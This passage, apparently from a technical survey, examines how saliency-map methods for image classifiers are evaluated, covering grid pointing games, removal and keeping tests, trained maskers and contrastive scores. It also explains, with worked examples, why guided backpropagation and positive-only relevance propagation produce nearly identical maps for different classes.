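RISE did poorly in Rao and colleagues' tests, but Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, 2025) rank it among the best of 12 methods. They add noise to each grid 100 times and keep only the pixels that reliably stay among the map's top $K$ percent. Their score is the share of those pixels that fall in the right cell.

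This rule probably favours RISE because it discards low values. Suppose a RISE map has a value of 0.5 throughout the target cell and 0.3 everywhere else. The top 25% of pixels all lie in the target cell, but the ordinary score is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9), or 0.36, which is close to chance.

Under the new rule, the maximum score depends on how many pixels are kept. A cell covers 25% of the grid, so if all of the top 50% of pixels pass the stability check, at most half of them can lie in the right cell. The maximum score is 0.83 at $K = 30$ and 1 at $K = 10$. Anani and colleagues found nearly perfect scores for several methods at $K = 10$ and suggest that keeping fewer pixels improves the focus on the right image, but part of the improvement comes from the higher maximum.

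In *Greedy PIG*, Axiotis, Abu-al-haija and colleagues (2023) count a map as correct if most of its 15,000 highest values lie in the right cell. Integrated Gradients was correct for 66% of maps and their own method for 83%. A noisy map with a quarter of its top values in each cell would almost never count as correct, so 66% is a much better result here than it would be under a rule with a chance level of 25%. They tested only 25 grids, or 100 maps.

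None of these rules uses negative attribution. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) adds measures that do, on the assumption that negative values mark evidence for other classes. These measures would catch a map with a few positive pixels in the dog's cell and large negative values across the rest of the dog. But a teapot doesn't have to lower the "dog" logit, so a lack of negative values in its cell shouldn't count as a mistake.

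### Grid scores of vision transformers

Researchers still use the grid game to compare new methods. In *DAVE*, Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026) tested a method for vision transformers on 500 grids and ran the energy version of the pointing game on ordinary ImageNet photographs. These are some of the results for a transformer trained with labels (ViT-B) and one trained without them (DINO-B). LeGrad adds up gradients of the attention maps, and the two LRP methods are forms of relevance propagation.

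| Method | ViT-B, grid | ViT-B, photograph | DINO-B, grid | DINO-B, photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-times-gradient | 32.7% | 55.3% | 33.3% | 70.0% |
| LeGrad | 47.7% | 80.1% | 29.0% | 82.3% |
| AttnLRP | 58.4% | 60.8% | 37.5% | 76.0% |
| Chefer-LRP | 55.0% | 80.8% | 50.0% | 81.6% |
| DAVE | 60.2% | 78.6% | 51.3% | 83.4% |

On DINO-B, LeGrad places 82.3% of its map inside the box on ordinary photographs but only 29.0% in the right cell of a grid, barely above chance. Its maps locate objects but hardly separate the four classes. On the photograph scores alone, LeGrad looks about as good as DAVE.

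The grid scores for DINO-B may be low partly because Wróbel and colleagues trained its head with cross-entropy, which lowered grid scores in experiments by Gairola and colleagues. Wróbel and colleagues also follow the common practice of dropping maps with no positive values, for which the score would be 0/0. This practice does not penalize a method that produces such maps in difficult cases, so papers should report the number of dropped maps with the score.

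### What the artificial layout leaves untested

In a grid of photographs, a dog in one photograph never overlaps a cat in another. The border between them is straight and each photograph fills a quarter of the image, so even a very coarse map can separate the two animals. Nishankar and colleagues point out that Swin-B and PVT-v2 end in a 7 by 7 array of cells, each covering 32 by 32 pixels of the input. A map that coarse could score well on the grid but be unable to separate a dog's paw from the cat beneath it in a single photograph.

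A map also gets full credit in the grid game for marking any part of the right photograph. If a classifier recognises waterbirds by the water, a map that marks the water scores 1, which is correct if the purpose is to check the method. But the map would also score 1 if the classifier had used the bird and the map wrongly marked the water.

In a natural scene, one object can also affect how the network interprets another. For example, a faucet may make an ambiguous white basin look more like a sink. DiFull rules out such interactions by design, and in the ordinary grid game the photographs come from unrelated scenes.

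Arias-Duart and colleagues argue that their grids stay close to the training data because only the borders between photographs are unusual. That is reasonable for a convolutional network's features away from the borders, but the classification head receives an average over four scenes. Suppose each of four photographs produces a logit of 14 for its own class and 0 for every other class. When the photographs are classified separately, each one's class has a probability above 99.9%. With average pooling over the grid, the logit for each of the four classes falls to 3.5, and its probability falls to about 3%. A method that explains probabilities is then explaining a much less confident prediction than those used to select the photographs for the test.

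Grids take transformers further from their usual conditions. Their attention layers can mix information from all four photographs, so the features may be unusual even far from the borders. A transformer also learns a code for each patch position, so a larger picture requires shrinking the photographs or stretching the codes. Rao and colleagues left transformers to future work. Extending DiFull to them would require blocking attention between cells in every layer, which would change the network much more than separate pooling does.

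## Removing or keeping image regions and reading every class score

In a removal test, the tester hides the region that an explanation map marks, runs the classifier again and compares the scores. The test works on ordinary photographs and needs no artificial grid. Unlike a test with hand-drawn boxes, it measures how the classifier responds, but the result also depends on what replaces the hidden pixels.

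### The procedure

1. Run the classifier on the original photograph and record the logits and probabilities of the target class and its rivals.
2. Turn the map into a region by taking a fixed share of its highest-valued pixels, such as 10%. Use the same share for every class and method.
3. Hide that region, run the classifier again and record the same scores.
4. Hide everything except that region and record the scores once more.
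5. Repeat the test with the rival's map, and with a control region of the same size and shape elsewhere in the image.

If the "dog" map marks what raised the "dog" logit, hiding its region should lower that logit more than hiding the control region does, and keeping only its region should preserve much of the logit. If the maps are also class-specific, hiding the "dog" map's region should lower the "dog" logit more than hiding the "cat" map's region does, and the reverse should hold for the "cat" logit. A method that produces the same map for both classes fails this comparison because the two removals result in the same altered photograph.

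For a difference map comparing "dog" with "cat", the relevant measure is the "dog" logit minus the "cat" logit. Hiding a region that favours "dog" should lower this difference, and hiding a region that favours "cat" should raise it.

The tester has to hide pixels in the input image rather than cells in the last feature grid. In a network with a pooled linear head, setting those cells to zero lowers the logit by exactly the CAM values in them, so a CAM map would pass that version of the test by construction.

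### Why hiding the cat makes "dog" more probable

In the three-region example, the dog, cat and background regions contribute 4, 1 and 1 to the "dog" logit and 1, 3 and 1 to the "cat" logit. Suppose whatever replaces a hidden region contributes nothing.

| Visible regions | "dog" logit | "cat" logit | Lead of "dog" | Probability of "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0.73 |
| All but the cat | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0.95 |
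| All but the dog | 2 | 4 | −2 | 0.12 |
| All but the background | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Dog only | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.95 |
| Cat only | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.12 |

In the second row, as described earlier, the "dog" logit falls, but the probability of "dog" rises because the "cat" logit falls more. Hiding the background also lowers the "dog" logit by 1, but the probability doesn't change because the "cat" logit falls by the same amount. The probability alone would not show either drop in the "dog" logit.

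With any number of classes, the change in the log-probability has two parts:

$$\Delta \log P_c = \Delta S_c - \Delta \log \sum_{c'} e^{S_{c'}}.$$

A change in the target's probability depends on both the evidence the target lost or gained and the change in the combined strength of all the classes. The probability alone doesn't show how large each part was, so the procedure also records the logits. For a question about two classes, the safest number to report is the lead of one class's logit over the other's, because the predicted probabilities determine only the differences between logits.

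Sakowicz (2022), in *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*, shows the same effect in RISE, which masks images at random. The paper divides a picture into three cells, one with a dog, one with a cat and one with neither. When the masks left most of the picture visible, RISE wrongly credited the empty cell for "dog", because that cell was usually visible together with the dog. The cat's cell received much less credit, because a visible cat took some probability away from "dog".

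Evidence that also supports a competing class can disappear from a probability-based map in this way. In another of Sakowicz's examples, a bull mastiff's eyes and snout appeared unimportant when the masks hid little of the image. Those features also raised the scores of "Shih-Tzu" and "Pug". The network probably needed them to recognise the dog, but they did little to distinguish it from the other short-faced breeds.

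### When keeping and removing disagree

In a real network, the effects of regions on a class score don't always add up as they do in the table. If a photograph shows two dogs, hiding either one may barely change the "dog" score because the other is enough for the prediction. Both dogs would then look unimportant when regions are removed one at a time, even though keeping only one of them would show that it is enough for the prediction.

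*Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) defines one region for the keeping test and another for the removal test. The smallest sufficient region is the smallest part of the image that allows a confident classification on its own, and the smallest destroying region is the smallest part whose removal prevents one. In a photograph of seals, the sufficient region was little more than part of one seal's face with its whiskers, and the classifier was still over 90% confident. The destroying region was much larger because it had to cover the evidence from all the seals.

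### Training a network to draw the masks

Instead of testing a finished map, one can search for a mask that does well on both tests. Let $M$ be a mask with values from 0 (hide) to 1 (keep), where a value in between blends the pixel with the fill. The mask gives two test images: $K$, which keeps only the marked region, and $R$, which removes it. Dabkowski and Gal look for the mask that minimises

$$-\log P_c(K) + w_1\,P_c(R)^{q} + w_2\,\text{area}(M) + w_3\,\text{roughness}(M).$$

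The first term rewards a high softmax probability for class $c$ when only the marked region is visible, and the second rewards a low probability when that region is removed. The area is the average mask value, so the third term favours small masks. The roughness, or total variation, is the sum of squared differences between neighbouring mask values, so the last term favours smooth masks. The weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ balance the terms, and an exponent $q$ below 1 helps push the probability in the second term very low.

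Searching for a mask separately for each image normally takes more than a hundred steps, and the mask tends to fit quirks of that image. Dabkowski and Gal therefore trained a second network, a masker, to produce the mask in one pass from the image and a class name. At first the masker always marked the dominant object, regardless of the class name, which satisfied the objective because they always gave it the correct class. They fixed this by giving it a wrong class 30% of the time and applying only the penalty on mask area in those cases, so that the best output was an empty mask.

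This makes the masks depend on the class, but this part of the training doesn't use the classifier. If a photograph of a beagle contains real evidence for "foxhound" and the masker is given "foxhound" as the wrong class, the masker learns to leave that evidence out. An empty "foxhound" mask would then show only that the photograph's label isn't "foxhound".

*Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability* (Phang, Park and Geras, 2020) compared design choices for such maskers on ImageNet. Some maskers were trained against a fixed ResNet-50, and others against a pool of classifiers that kept learning from masked images. The table gives the localisation error, which is the share of images where a box drawn around the mask does not match the object's true box. A box around the whole image has an error of 50.9%.

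| Training goal | Fixed classifier | Classifiers that keep learning |
|---|---|---|
| Class recognisable in the kept part | 39.8% | 40.3% |
| Class improbable in the rest | 41.2% | 34.0% |
| Prediction uncertain in the rest | 39.7% | 34.3% |
| Recognisable in the kept part, uncertain in the rest | 35.7% | 33.4% |

Combining the two goals helped in both settings, and the moving classifiers gave better boxes whenever the goal involved the removed part. But a masker trained against many classifiers learns to find regions that any classifier might use. Phang and colleagues warn that it may be inadequate for interpreting one particular classifier, so there is less reason to treat its output as an explanation, even though the boxes are better. Their masker also doesn't take a class as input, so it can't produce separate maps for "dog" and "cat".

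### The Explainer and its loss

Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Classify*, trained a masking network, which they call the Explainer, to produce a separate mask for every class at once. It explains VGG-16 and ResNet-50 classifiers that they had adapted to the multi-label photographs of PASCAL VOC 2007 and COCO and then frozen.

During training, the photograph's labels divide the masks into two groups. Taking the highest value at each pixel merges the masks of the labelled classes into a target mask $m$, and merges all the others into a non-target mask $n$. The loss has four terms:

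$$L = L_c + \lambda_e L_e + \lambda_a L_a + \lambda_{tv} L_{tv}.$$

- $L_c$ is the binary cross-entropy of the classifier's output on the image with only $m$ visible. It is low when the classifier finds every labelled class there and no others.
- $L_e = \frac{1}{C}\sum_c \tilde p_c \log \tilde p_c$ is the negative entropy of the output $\tilde p$ on the rest of the image, where $C$ is the number of classes. It rewards masks that leave no class standing out in the remainder.
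- $L_a$ adds the average values of $m$ and $n$, which keeps both small. It also penalises a labelled class's own mask for covering less than a minimum or more than a maximum share of the image.
- $L_{tv}$ penalises differences between neighbouring pixels in $m$ and $n$.

With softmax probabilities, the second term is lowest when all the logits are equal, however high they are. With separate sigmoids, each class's contribution is lowest at a probability of $1/e$, about 0.37. In both cases, minimizing the term does not require the "dog" score to reach zero once the dog is hidden.

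The loss also doesn't penalize the Explainer for swapping the masks of two classes that are both labelled in a training photograph. If the labels are "dog" and "cat", the "dog" mask can show the cat and the "cat" mask the dog without changing the merged mask $m$ or any term of the loss. The Explainer can learn which mask belongs to which animal only from photographs that have one label and not the other, where a mask for the absent class adds to the area penalty.

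### What the Explainer's results measure

To test the masks, Stalder and colleagues took VOC test photographs that each contained one of five classes. They applied the five class masks to each photograph, one at a time, and recorded VGG-16's softmax probability for the class in the photograph. They turned the masks into regions at nine thresholds, from 0.1 to 0.9, and averaged the results. In the table, the rival class is "dog" for cats, "cat" for dogs, "person" for cars and "car" for people.

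| Photographs with a | No mask | Own mask, Explainer | Own mask, Grad-CAM | Rival's mask, Explainer | Rival's mask, Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 72.8% | 60.6% | 43.7% | 6.3% | 9.0% |
| Dog | 58.0% | 57.6% | 41.9% | 5.9% | 8.2% |
| Car | 70.5% | 62.9% | 50.2% | 7.1% | 8.9% |
| Person | 69.4% | 71.0% | 56.4% | 6.2% | 8.2% |

For the fifth class, "bottle", Grad-CAM's own mask did slightly better, at 16.1% against 15.3%. Stalder and colleagues conclude that their masks keep the classifier confident when the class is right and leave it "completely uncertain" when the class is wrong.

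The low scores for the wrong masks are weaker evidence of class specificity than they seem, because most photographs of a dog contain no cat. The "cat" mask for such a photograph can simply be blank, which leaves the classifier with a black image. Consistent with this, on photographs of cars, the Explainer's masks for "bottle", "cat" and "dog" all left "car" at about 6.7%, and Grad-CAM's masks left it at 6.5% to 6.9%. These look like the scores "car" gets on a nearly black picture. To show that the masks separate two animals, the test would have to use only photographs with both.

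Averaging over thresholds also favours the Explainer. Its masks are nearly binary, so a threshold of 0.9 keeps about as much of the image as one of 0.1. A Grad-CAM map fades gradually, so a threshold of 0.9 keeps only a small spot. These high thresholds may account for part of Grad-CAM's lower score for the right class.

Stalder and colleagues also compared the merged masks with hand-drawn object outlines in 210 VOC photographs and 1,000 from COCO. They measured accuracy, the share of pixels where the mask agrees with the outline, and overlap, the area the mask and outline share divided by the total area they cover. Both measures allow for partial mask values.

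| Dataset and classifier | Explainer, accuracy | Empty mask, accuracy | Explainer, overlap | Full mask, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, VGG-16 | 74.6% | 66.3% | 38.0% | 33.7% |
| VOC, ResNet-50 | 73.6% | 66.3% | 34.2% | 33.7% |
| COCO, VGG-16 | 69.9% | 70.4% | 31.6% | 29.6% |
| COCO, ResNet-50 | 65.3% | 70.4% | 27.4% | 29.6% |

On VOC, the Explainer beat Grad-CAM in both accuracy and overlap with both classifiers. On COCO, a mask that marks nothing was more accurate than the Explainer, and for ResNet-50 a mask that marks everything had better overlap than the Explainer. Stalder and colleagues acknowledge that COCO was harder to explain with ResNet-50. Object outlines also don't show what a classifier uses. For example, several methods, including the Explainer, marked the tracks in a photograph of a train.

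One test photograph gives some better evidence that the Explainer follows the classifier and not just the labels. The photograph contains no bottle, but the Explainer drew a strong mask for "bottle", and the classifier gave "bottle" a probability of over 60%. A network that had only learned to outline real objects would be less likely to make the same mistake. A systematic count of such shared errors would be more persuasive than the average scores.

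### Why a good training score proves little

A masker can lower its loss by finding patterns that affect the classifier in unexpected ways. Dabkowski and Gal show a mask that changes a photograph almost invisibly, yet stops the classifier from recognising the "tabby cat" in it. This mask is excellent by the removal criterion but worthless as an explanation, because it removed hardly any of the cat.

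Keeping only one region can also mislead, because the classifier may treat the mask's outline as evidence. In principle, a masker could raise the dog score by cutting a dog-shaped piece out of a sofa. Smoothness penalties make fine patterns harder to produce but don't rule out a smooth silhouette.

Another weakness is that the fill itself can affect the scores. Stalder and colleagues note that their classifier gives relatively high scores to all classes when the image is entirely black. Blacking out the dog can therefore make the scores more even, which $L_e$ rewards, partly because of the black pixels and regardless of what evidence the dog contained.

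An independent test should avoid the kind of alteration used in training. Dabkowski and Gal cropped the photograph to the tightest rectangle around the marked region, enlarged the crop to the classifier's input size, and calculated

$$s = \log \max(a, 0.05) - \log p,$$

where $a$ is the crop's share of the image and $p$ is the probability of the class. Lower is better. With GoogLeNet, their masker scored 0.318, excitation backpropagation 0.415, and a box covering the central half of the image 0.645.

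Even this score is easy to do well on in some settings. Halving the crop's area improves it by 0.69, as much as doubling the probability would. Phang and colleagues used it on 50,000 images held out from the masker's training. A box covering the central half of the image, which depends on neither the classifier nor the class, scored −0.09, while the best trained masker they tried on those images scored −0.03 (lower is better). Yet the box gave the wrong location for the object 68.1% of the time.

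### The confidence-drop results for CASE

The contrastive method CASE was the only one to pass the class-switch test on every network. Williamson and colleagues also checked whether its maps were more faithful. They removed the top 5% of pixels from correctly classified ImageNet photographs and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. The average falls, in percentage points, were:

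| Method | ConvNeXt-Large | DenseNet-201 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASE | 20.5 | 11.6 | 14.1 | 13.2 |
| Score-CAM | 20.6 | 12.5 | 13.5 | 14.7 |
| LayerCAM | 16.9 | 12.5 | 14.1 | 15.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 19.2 | 11.3 | 13.6 | 13.3 |
| Ablation-CAM | 17.0 | 11.4 | 13.4 | 13.5 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 18.7 | 12.4 | 14.0 | 10.2 |

On DenseNet and ResNet, CASE did not differ statistically significantly from any of the other methods. It did significantly better than LayerCAM and Ablation-CAM on ConvNeXt, and significantly worse than LayerCAM and Score-CAM on VGG. The paper's text also lists Grad-CAM++ among the methods that beat CASE on VGG, but its table shows a smaller fall for Grad-CAM++ than for CASE. So the more class-specific maps were generally no more faithful by this measure. The comparison has no control region, so it is hard to say how much of a 13-point fall would result from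 removing any 5% of the pixels.

Williamson and colleagues suggest that the features unique to a class may affect its probability less than the features it shares with other classes. A small calculation supports this. Suppose "snow leopard" has a logit of 10, "tiger" has 8, and the other 998 classes have 0, so "snow leopard" has a probability of 0.85. Hiding a face that adds 3 to both cats' logits lowers that probability to 0.49, because both logits fall relative to those of the other 998 classes. Hiding a patch of spots that adds 1 to the "snow leopard" logit alone lowers it only to 0.67.

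A map that marks the face scores much better on the confidence-drop measure than one that marks the spots. But hiding the face leaves the snow leopard's lead over the tiger at 2, while hiding the spots cuts it to 1, so the spots are the better explanation of why the network chose "snow leopard" over "tiger". The VGG results therefore count against CASE as an explanation of confidence, but they don't test it as an explanation of the choice between two classes. To test that, Williamson and colleagues would have had to record the competing class's score too.

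### Scores designed for contrastive maps

In November 2025, Elisha and colleagues proposed four removal scores that use more than one class. Each score is the area under the curve produced by removing the highest-ranked 10% of pixels, then 20%, and so on up to 90%. A group is a set of at least five related classes, such as types of car.

| Score | Question | Quantity measured after each removal |
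|---|---|---|
| CCS | Why A and not B? | A's probability minus B's |
| CGC | Why A and not the rest of its group? | Half the sum of A's fall and the group's average rise |
| PGS | Why this group? | The group's average fall |
| CGS | Why this group and not that one? | Half the sum of the first group's average fall and the second's average rise |

In CCS, the map under test shows which pixels favour class B over the predicted class, A. Removing those pixels should therefore increase A's advantage, the opposite of the effect expected in an ordinary removal test. In the dog-and-cat example, hiding the cat raises the gap between the two probabilities from 0.46 to 0.91.

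The researchers adapted ten combinations of method and network type to each kind of question, for instance by computing Grad-CAM on the difference between two logits. Iterated Integrated Attributions (IIA), which accumulates gradients over several layers, had the highest CCS on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, at 25.07. Grad-CAM scored 22.64, Score-CAM 22.10, SHAP 15.91 and Integrated Gradients 13.48. IIA also came first on the other three scores. Three of the paper's four authors had helped develop IIA, so a replication by another group would be valuable.

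CCS records the gap after removal without subtracting the gap before, so a map of irrelevant pixels gets a positive score whenever A starts ahead. In the example, hiding only the background leaves the gap at 0.46. The problem could be worse when A and B are "sports car" and "convertible" and the photograph shows one car. A map that marked only the road would leave the car intact and A well ahead through most of the removals. A correct map would mark features on the car, and removing those might damage the evidence for both classes. These rankings don't show how serious the problem is, but scoring a map of the background alone would.

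The scale of the group scores is also unclear. Probabilities sum to one, so the average fall in a group of five or more classes can't exceed 20 percentage points. The reported PGS values run from about 26 to 47, so they can't be percentages under the printed formula. The ranking of methods may still be correct if the same scaling applies to every method.

Older contrastive scores rank the methods differently. On CDROP, one of these scores, IIA came third on ImageNet with ResNet-50, behind Score-CAM and Grad-CAM. Elisha and colleagues take this as a sign that CDROP is flawed, partly because IIA's maps look focused. They also object that CDROP inherits an unstable threshold and a multiplication of probabilities from an earlier score. This technical objection is reasonable, but the look of IIA's maps can't show which score is right, because the scores are meant to replace judging maps by eye.

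### Filling the region with evidence for the rival

A question about two classes suggests another way to fill the hidden region, which is to use pixels from a picture of the rival. Eckstein, Jefferis and colleagues (2021), in *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals*, did this with generated images:

1. For each pair of classes, train a cycle-GAN, a generative network that translates images of one class into the other and back.
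2. Translate a real image of class $i$ into class $j$, and keep the pair only if the classifier gives the new image a probability of at least 0.8 for $j$.
3. Copy the region that the map marks from the real image into the translated one.
4. Record how far the probability of $i$ rises, and repeat for regions of increasing size.

The DAC score is the area under the curve of that rise plotted against the size of the region. A high score means that transplanting a small region was enough to restore the original class. Unlike blacking out a region, this method can also show that the absence of an object is evidence for a class, because the translated image contains the missing object.

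Eckstein and colleagues compared ordinary maps with versions that use the translated image as their reference. In one dataset, the network sorted electron microscope images of fruit fly synapses by neurotransmitter, which human experts can't do. In another, Disc-B, each image showed two of three shapes, and the network had to name the missing one.

| Map | Synapses, ordinary | Synapses, with translated image | Disc-B, ordinary | Disc-B, with translated image |
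|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.91 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Random map | 0.41 | – | 0.48 | – |
| Difference between the two images | – | 0.63 | – | 0.91 |

(DeepLIFT compares the network's activations with those for a reference image.)

The last row scores a plain subtraction of the two images, which shows how much of the gain comes from knowing where they differ. Subtraction doesn't use the classifier, yet on synapses it beat every ordinary map. Only a method's margin over subtraction, such as DeepLIFT's 0.79 against 0.63, suggests that its map identified which differences affected the classifier's output. On Disc-B that margin was at most 0.04.

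The method suits problems with a few similar-looking classes. ImageNet's 1,000 classes form 499,500 pairs, and each pair needs its own cycle-GAN. Eckstein and colleagues also doubt that a cycle-GAN could translate an image of a mouse into one of a tree. Discarding failed translations can bias the results towards images that are easy to translate.

### Choosing the fill-in

Any fill used to replace a removed region can itself affect the class scores. Dabkowski and Gal note that a green patch may count as grass and so raise the score for "giraffe". Blur avoids hard edges but leaves much of the evidence when the scene consists of broad shapes, such as a seashore or mountains. Dabkowski and Gal therefore randomly varied the fill during training, using a blurred copy of the image half the time and a random colour with noise otherwise, so that the masker couldn't adapt to one kind.

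Partly transparent masks hide less than they appear to. Sakowicz darkened 50 ImageNet photographs and found that 40% of the original brightness was enough for the correct class to rank first in 90% of them. A mask value of 0.4 on a black background can therefore leave an object fully recognisable, so turning the mask into a strict keep-or-hide region first is safer. However, the position of a strict edge can also affect the result. When Sakowicz moved the mask borders so that they cut through a goldfish, that fish lost importance and another fish in the picture became the most salient.

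Generated background looks more natural, and in the earlier ptarmigan photograph it removed the misleading effect of random noise. But if a cat's tail is visible at the edge of the hole, a generator may paint the cat back in. For maskers trained against a fixed classifier, Phang and colleagues found a localisation error of 36.1% without any special fill, 36.2% with blur, and 39.4% and 39.6% with two generative networks. One of those networks had learned to fill only rectangular holes, which may have worsened its result.

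Another option is to remove the marked pixels from the training images and train new classifiers on the result, so that the networks aren't tested on a kind of image they weren't trained on. When Phang and colleagues did this, accuracy fell steeply as they removed more pixels. This shows that the marked pixels carried information about the class, but the original classifier may have used different information.

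Elisha and colleagues filled removed regions with black pixels and report that blur, noise and inpainting gave similar results. This suggests that the choice of fill matters little for rankings averaged over thousands of images, but it can still matter for a single photograph. In that case, it helps to run the classifier on the fill alone, to see which classes it favours, and to repeat the test with at least two unrelated fills. If the lead of "dog" over "cat" grows by a similar amount whether black, blur or generated background covers the cat, the change probably comes from removing the cat rather than from the fill.

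## Why some methods draw the same map for every class

Guided backpropagation failed both the class-switch test and the restricted pointing game because it drew almost the same map for every class. Several forms of relevance propagation have the same fault. Working back from the class score to the pixels, these methods keep positive signals and discard negative ones. The resulting maps are less noisy than the plain gradient, but they lose the evidence against a class, which the network partly relies on to separate dogs from cats.

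### The backward rules

Many image classifiers alternate linear layers with ReLU units, which output zero if their total input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. Let $a_j$ be the output of unit $j$, $w_{ij}$ the weight from unit $i$ to unit $j$ in the next layer, and $R_j$ the signal that reaches unit $j$ from above during the backward pass. The plain gradient blocks the signal at units that were inactive for this photograph:

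$$R_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,\mathbb{1}[a_j>0]\,R_j.$$

Here $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Guided backpropagation also blocks every negative signal:

$$R_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,\mathbb{1}[a_j>0]\,\mathbb{1}[R_j>0]\,R_j.$$

Deconvolution blocks negative signals but ignores whether the unit was active. Positive-only relevance propagation, or the $z^+$ rule, divides each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions:

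$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{(a_i w_{ij})^+}{\sum_k (a_k w_{kj})^+}\,R_j,$$

where $(\cdot)^+$ replaces negative values with zero. Excitation backpropagation uses the same rule under another name.

### A network small enough to trace by hand

Suppose a picture has a dog region with brightness 3 and a cat region with brightness 2. Four hidden units each copy the brightness of one region, and two classes read the units with these invented weights:

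| Unit | Region | Output | Weight to "dog" | Weight to "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dog | 3 | 3 | −4 |
| 2 | Dog | 3 | −1 | 3 |
| 3 | Cat | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| 4 | Cat | 2 | −4 | 3 |

The "dog" logit is 9 − 3 + 6 − 8 = 4, and the "cat" logit is −12 + 9 − 2 + 6 = 1.

For "dog", the plain gradient is 3 − 1 = 2 in the dog region and 3 − 4 = −1 in the cat region. For "cat", it is −1 in the dog region and 2 in the cat region, so the maps are clearly different.

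Guided backpropagation sets the −1 and the −4 to zero, so each region is left with a 3 whether the method is explaining "dog" or "cat".

Under the $z^+$ rule, the positive contributions to "dog" are 9 from unit 1 and 6 from unit 3, so the dog region receives 60% of the logit and the cat region 40%. The positive contributions to "cat" are 9 from unit 2 and 6 from unit 4, which gives the same split.

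| Rule | "dog" map (dog region, cat region) | "cat" map (dog region, cat region) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 2, −1 | −1, 2 |
| Guided backpropagation | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Positive-only relevance | 2.4, 1.6 | 0.6, 0.4 |

The two relevance maps differ only in scale, and this difference disappears when software rescales them for display. In each map, the two relevance values have a ratio of 3 to 2, the same as the ratio of the two brightnesses, so the method has only copied the picture.

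These weights make the positive parts match exactly. Real networks don't have weights arranged this way, so their nearly equal maps need a further explanation.

### Guided backpropagation as image reconstruction

In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved that guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image in a simple random network. The network has one convolutional layer with many filters, a ReLU, and a fully connected layer that computes the logits. All its weights are drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero.

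The filters point in all directions, but for any one patch of the image, the ReLU is active only for those that point to the same side as the patch. When we average these active filters, their sideways components cancel, so the average points along the patch. Guided backpropagation multiplies each active filter by the positive part of the weight that connects it to the chosen class, then adds the results. If the weights have standard deviation $s$, that positive part averages $s/\sqrt{2\pi}$ whichever class we choose. The sum is therefore a copy of the patch, and the copies together make up the image.

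With the plain gradient, the connecting weights keep their signs and average to zero, so the result is noise. Deconvolution also gives noise in this network because it includes the inactive filters. But if the network has max-pooling, which passes on only the largest value in each small window, deconvolution recovers most of the information about which filters were active, so it produces an image.

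This works with a realistic number of filters only if the filters are small. Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand filters, each covering 3 by 3 colour pixels, are enough for an error below 0.1. With a fully connected hidden layer instead, 4,096 units produced only noise. Even 70,000 units, on a reduced image, gave a worse picture than 64 convolutional filters.

The account is less rigorous for trained weights, which are not random. Nie and colleagues argue that trained filters respond mostly to edges and other learned patterns, so flat patches drop out and the reconstruction looks like a clean outline of the object. They also compared two neurons in VGG-16's first fully connected layer and found nearly identical histograms of incoming weights. They infer that every neuron in that layer sends back nearly the same filtered image. That doesn't follow, because two neurons can have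 the same histogram with the weights in quite different places.

Their experiments on the trained network are more convincing. They drew maps for two random classes on each of 10,000 ImageNet images. The average distance between the two maps was much larger for plain gradients than for guided backpropagation or deconvolution. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly, so that VGG-16 classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, while the maps from the other two methods hardly changed.

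### Products of non-negative matrices

For the $z^+$ rule, Sixt and colleagues give a different explanation. Each layer's rule amounts to multiplication by a matrix $Z_l$ with no negative entries, so the map for class $c$ is

$$R^{(0)} = Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n\,v_c.$$

The matrices depend on the photograph and the weights. The class appears only in the starting vector $v_c$, and a long product of non-negative matrices tends to erase the difference between starting vectors.

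Suppose each layer has two units, and every layer keeps 70% of a unit's relevance in place and moves 30% to the other unit. The relevance for "dog" starts at (1, 0) and for "cat" at (0, 1). After one layer, they are (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7). Each layer multiplies the gap between the two classes by 0.4, so after five layers they are about (0.505, 0.495) and (0.495, 0.505).

The theorem covers an infinite sequence of non-negative matrices that approaches a limit, provided that no column of the limit is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. The product then approaches a matrix of rank one, which has the form $u\gamma^{\top}$ for two fixed vectors $u$ and $\gamma$. For any starting vector,

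$$u\gamma^{\top}v_c = (\gamma^{\top}v_c)\,u.$$

The bracket is a single number, so the class can change only the scale or the sign of the map.

Real networks have finitely many layers, so Sixt and colleagues measured how closely the directions align in practice. They replaced the signal at a late layer with two random vectors, propagated both back through the network, and compared the directions of the results. For most of the modified rules they tested, the cosine similarity reached at least 0.99. They also drew VGG-16's $z^+$ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on one photograph and scaled both to the range 0 to 1. The absolute differences between the two maps added up to 0.000371.

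The conditions on the columns matter in convolutional networks. A 1 by 1 convolution doesn't mix locations, so the signals converge separately at each location, and the class can still affect each location's brightness. Larger filters overlap and spread the convergence over the image, though more slowly than fully connected layers do.

Many programs use a signed rule for the fully connected layers and a positive-biased rule only for the convolutions. Sixt and colleagues found that, on VGG-16, this combination lets the last layers change the coarse shading of the map but not its fine detail. Coarse shading is enough to pick out one photograph in a grid, which may be why positive-only relevance propagation could do well in the grid pointing game despite this theorem.

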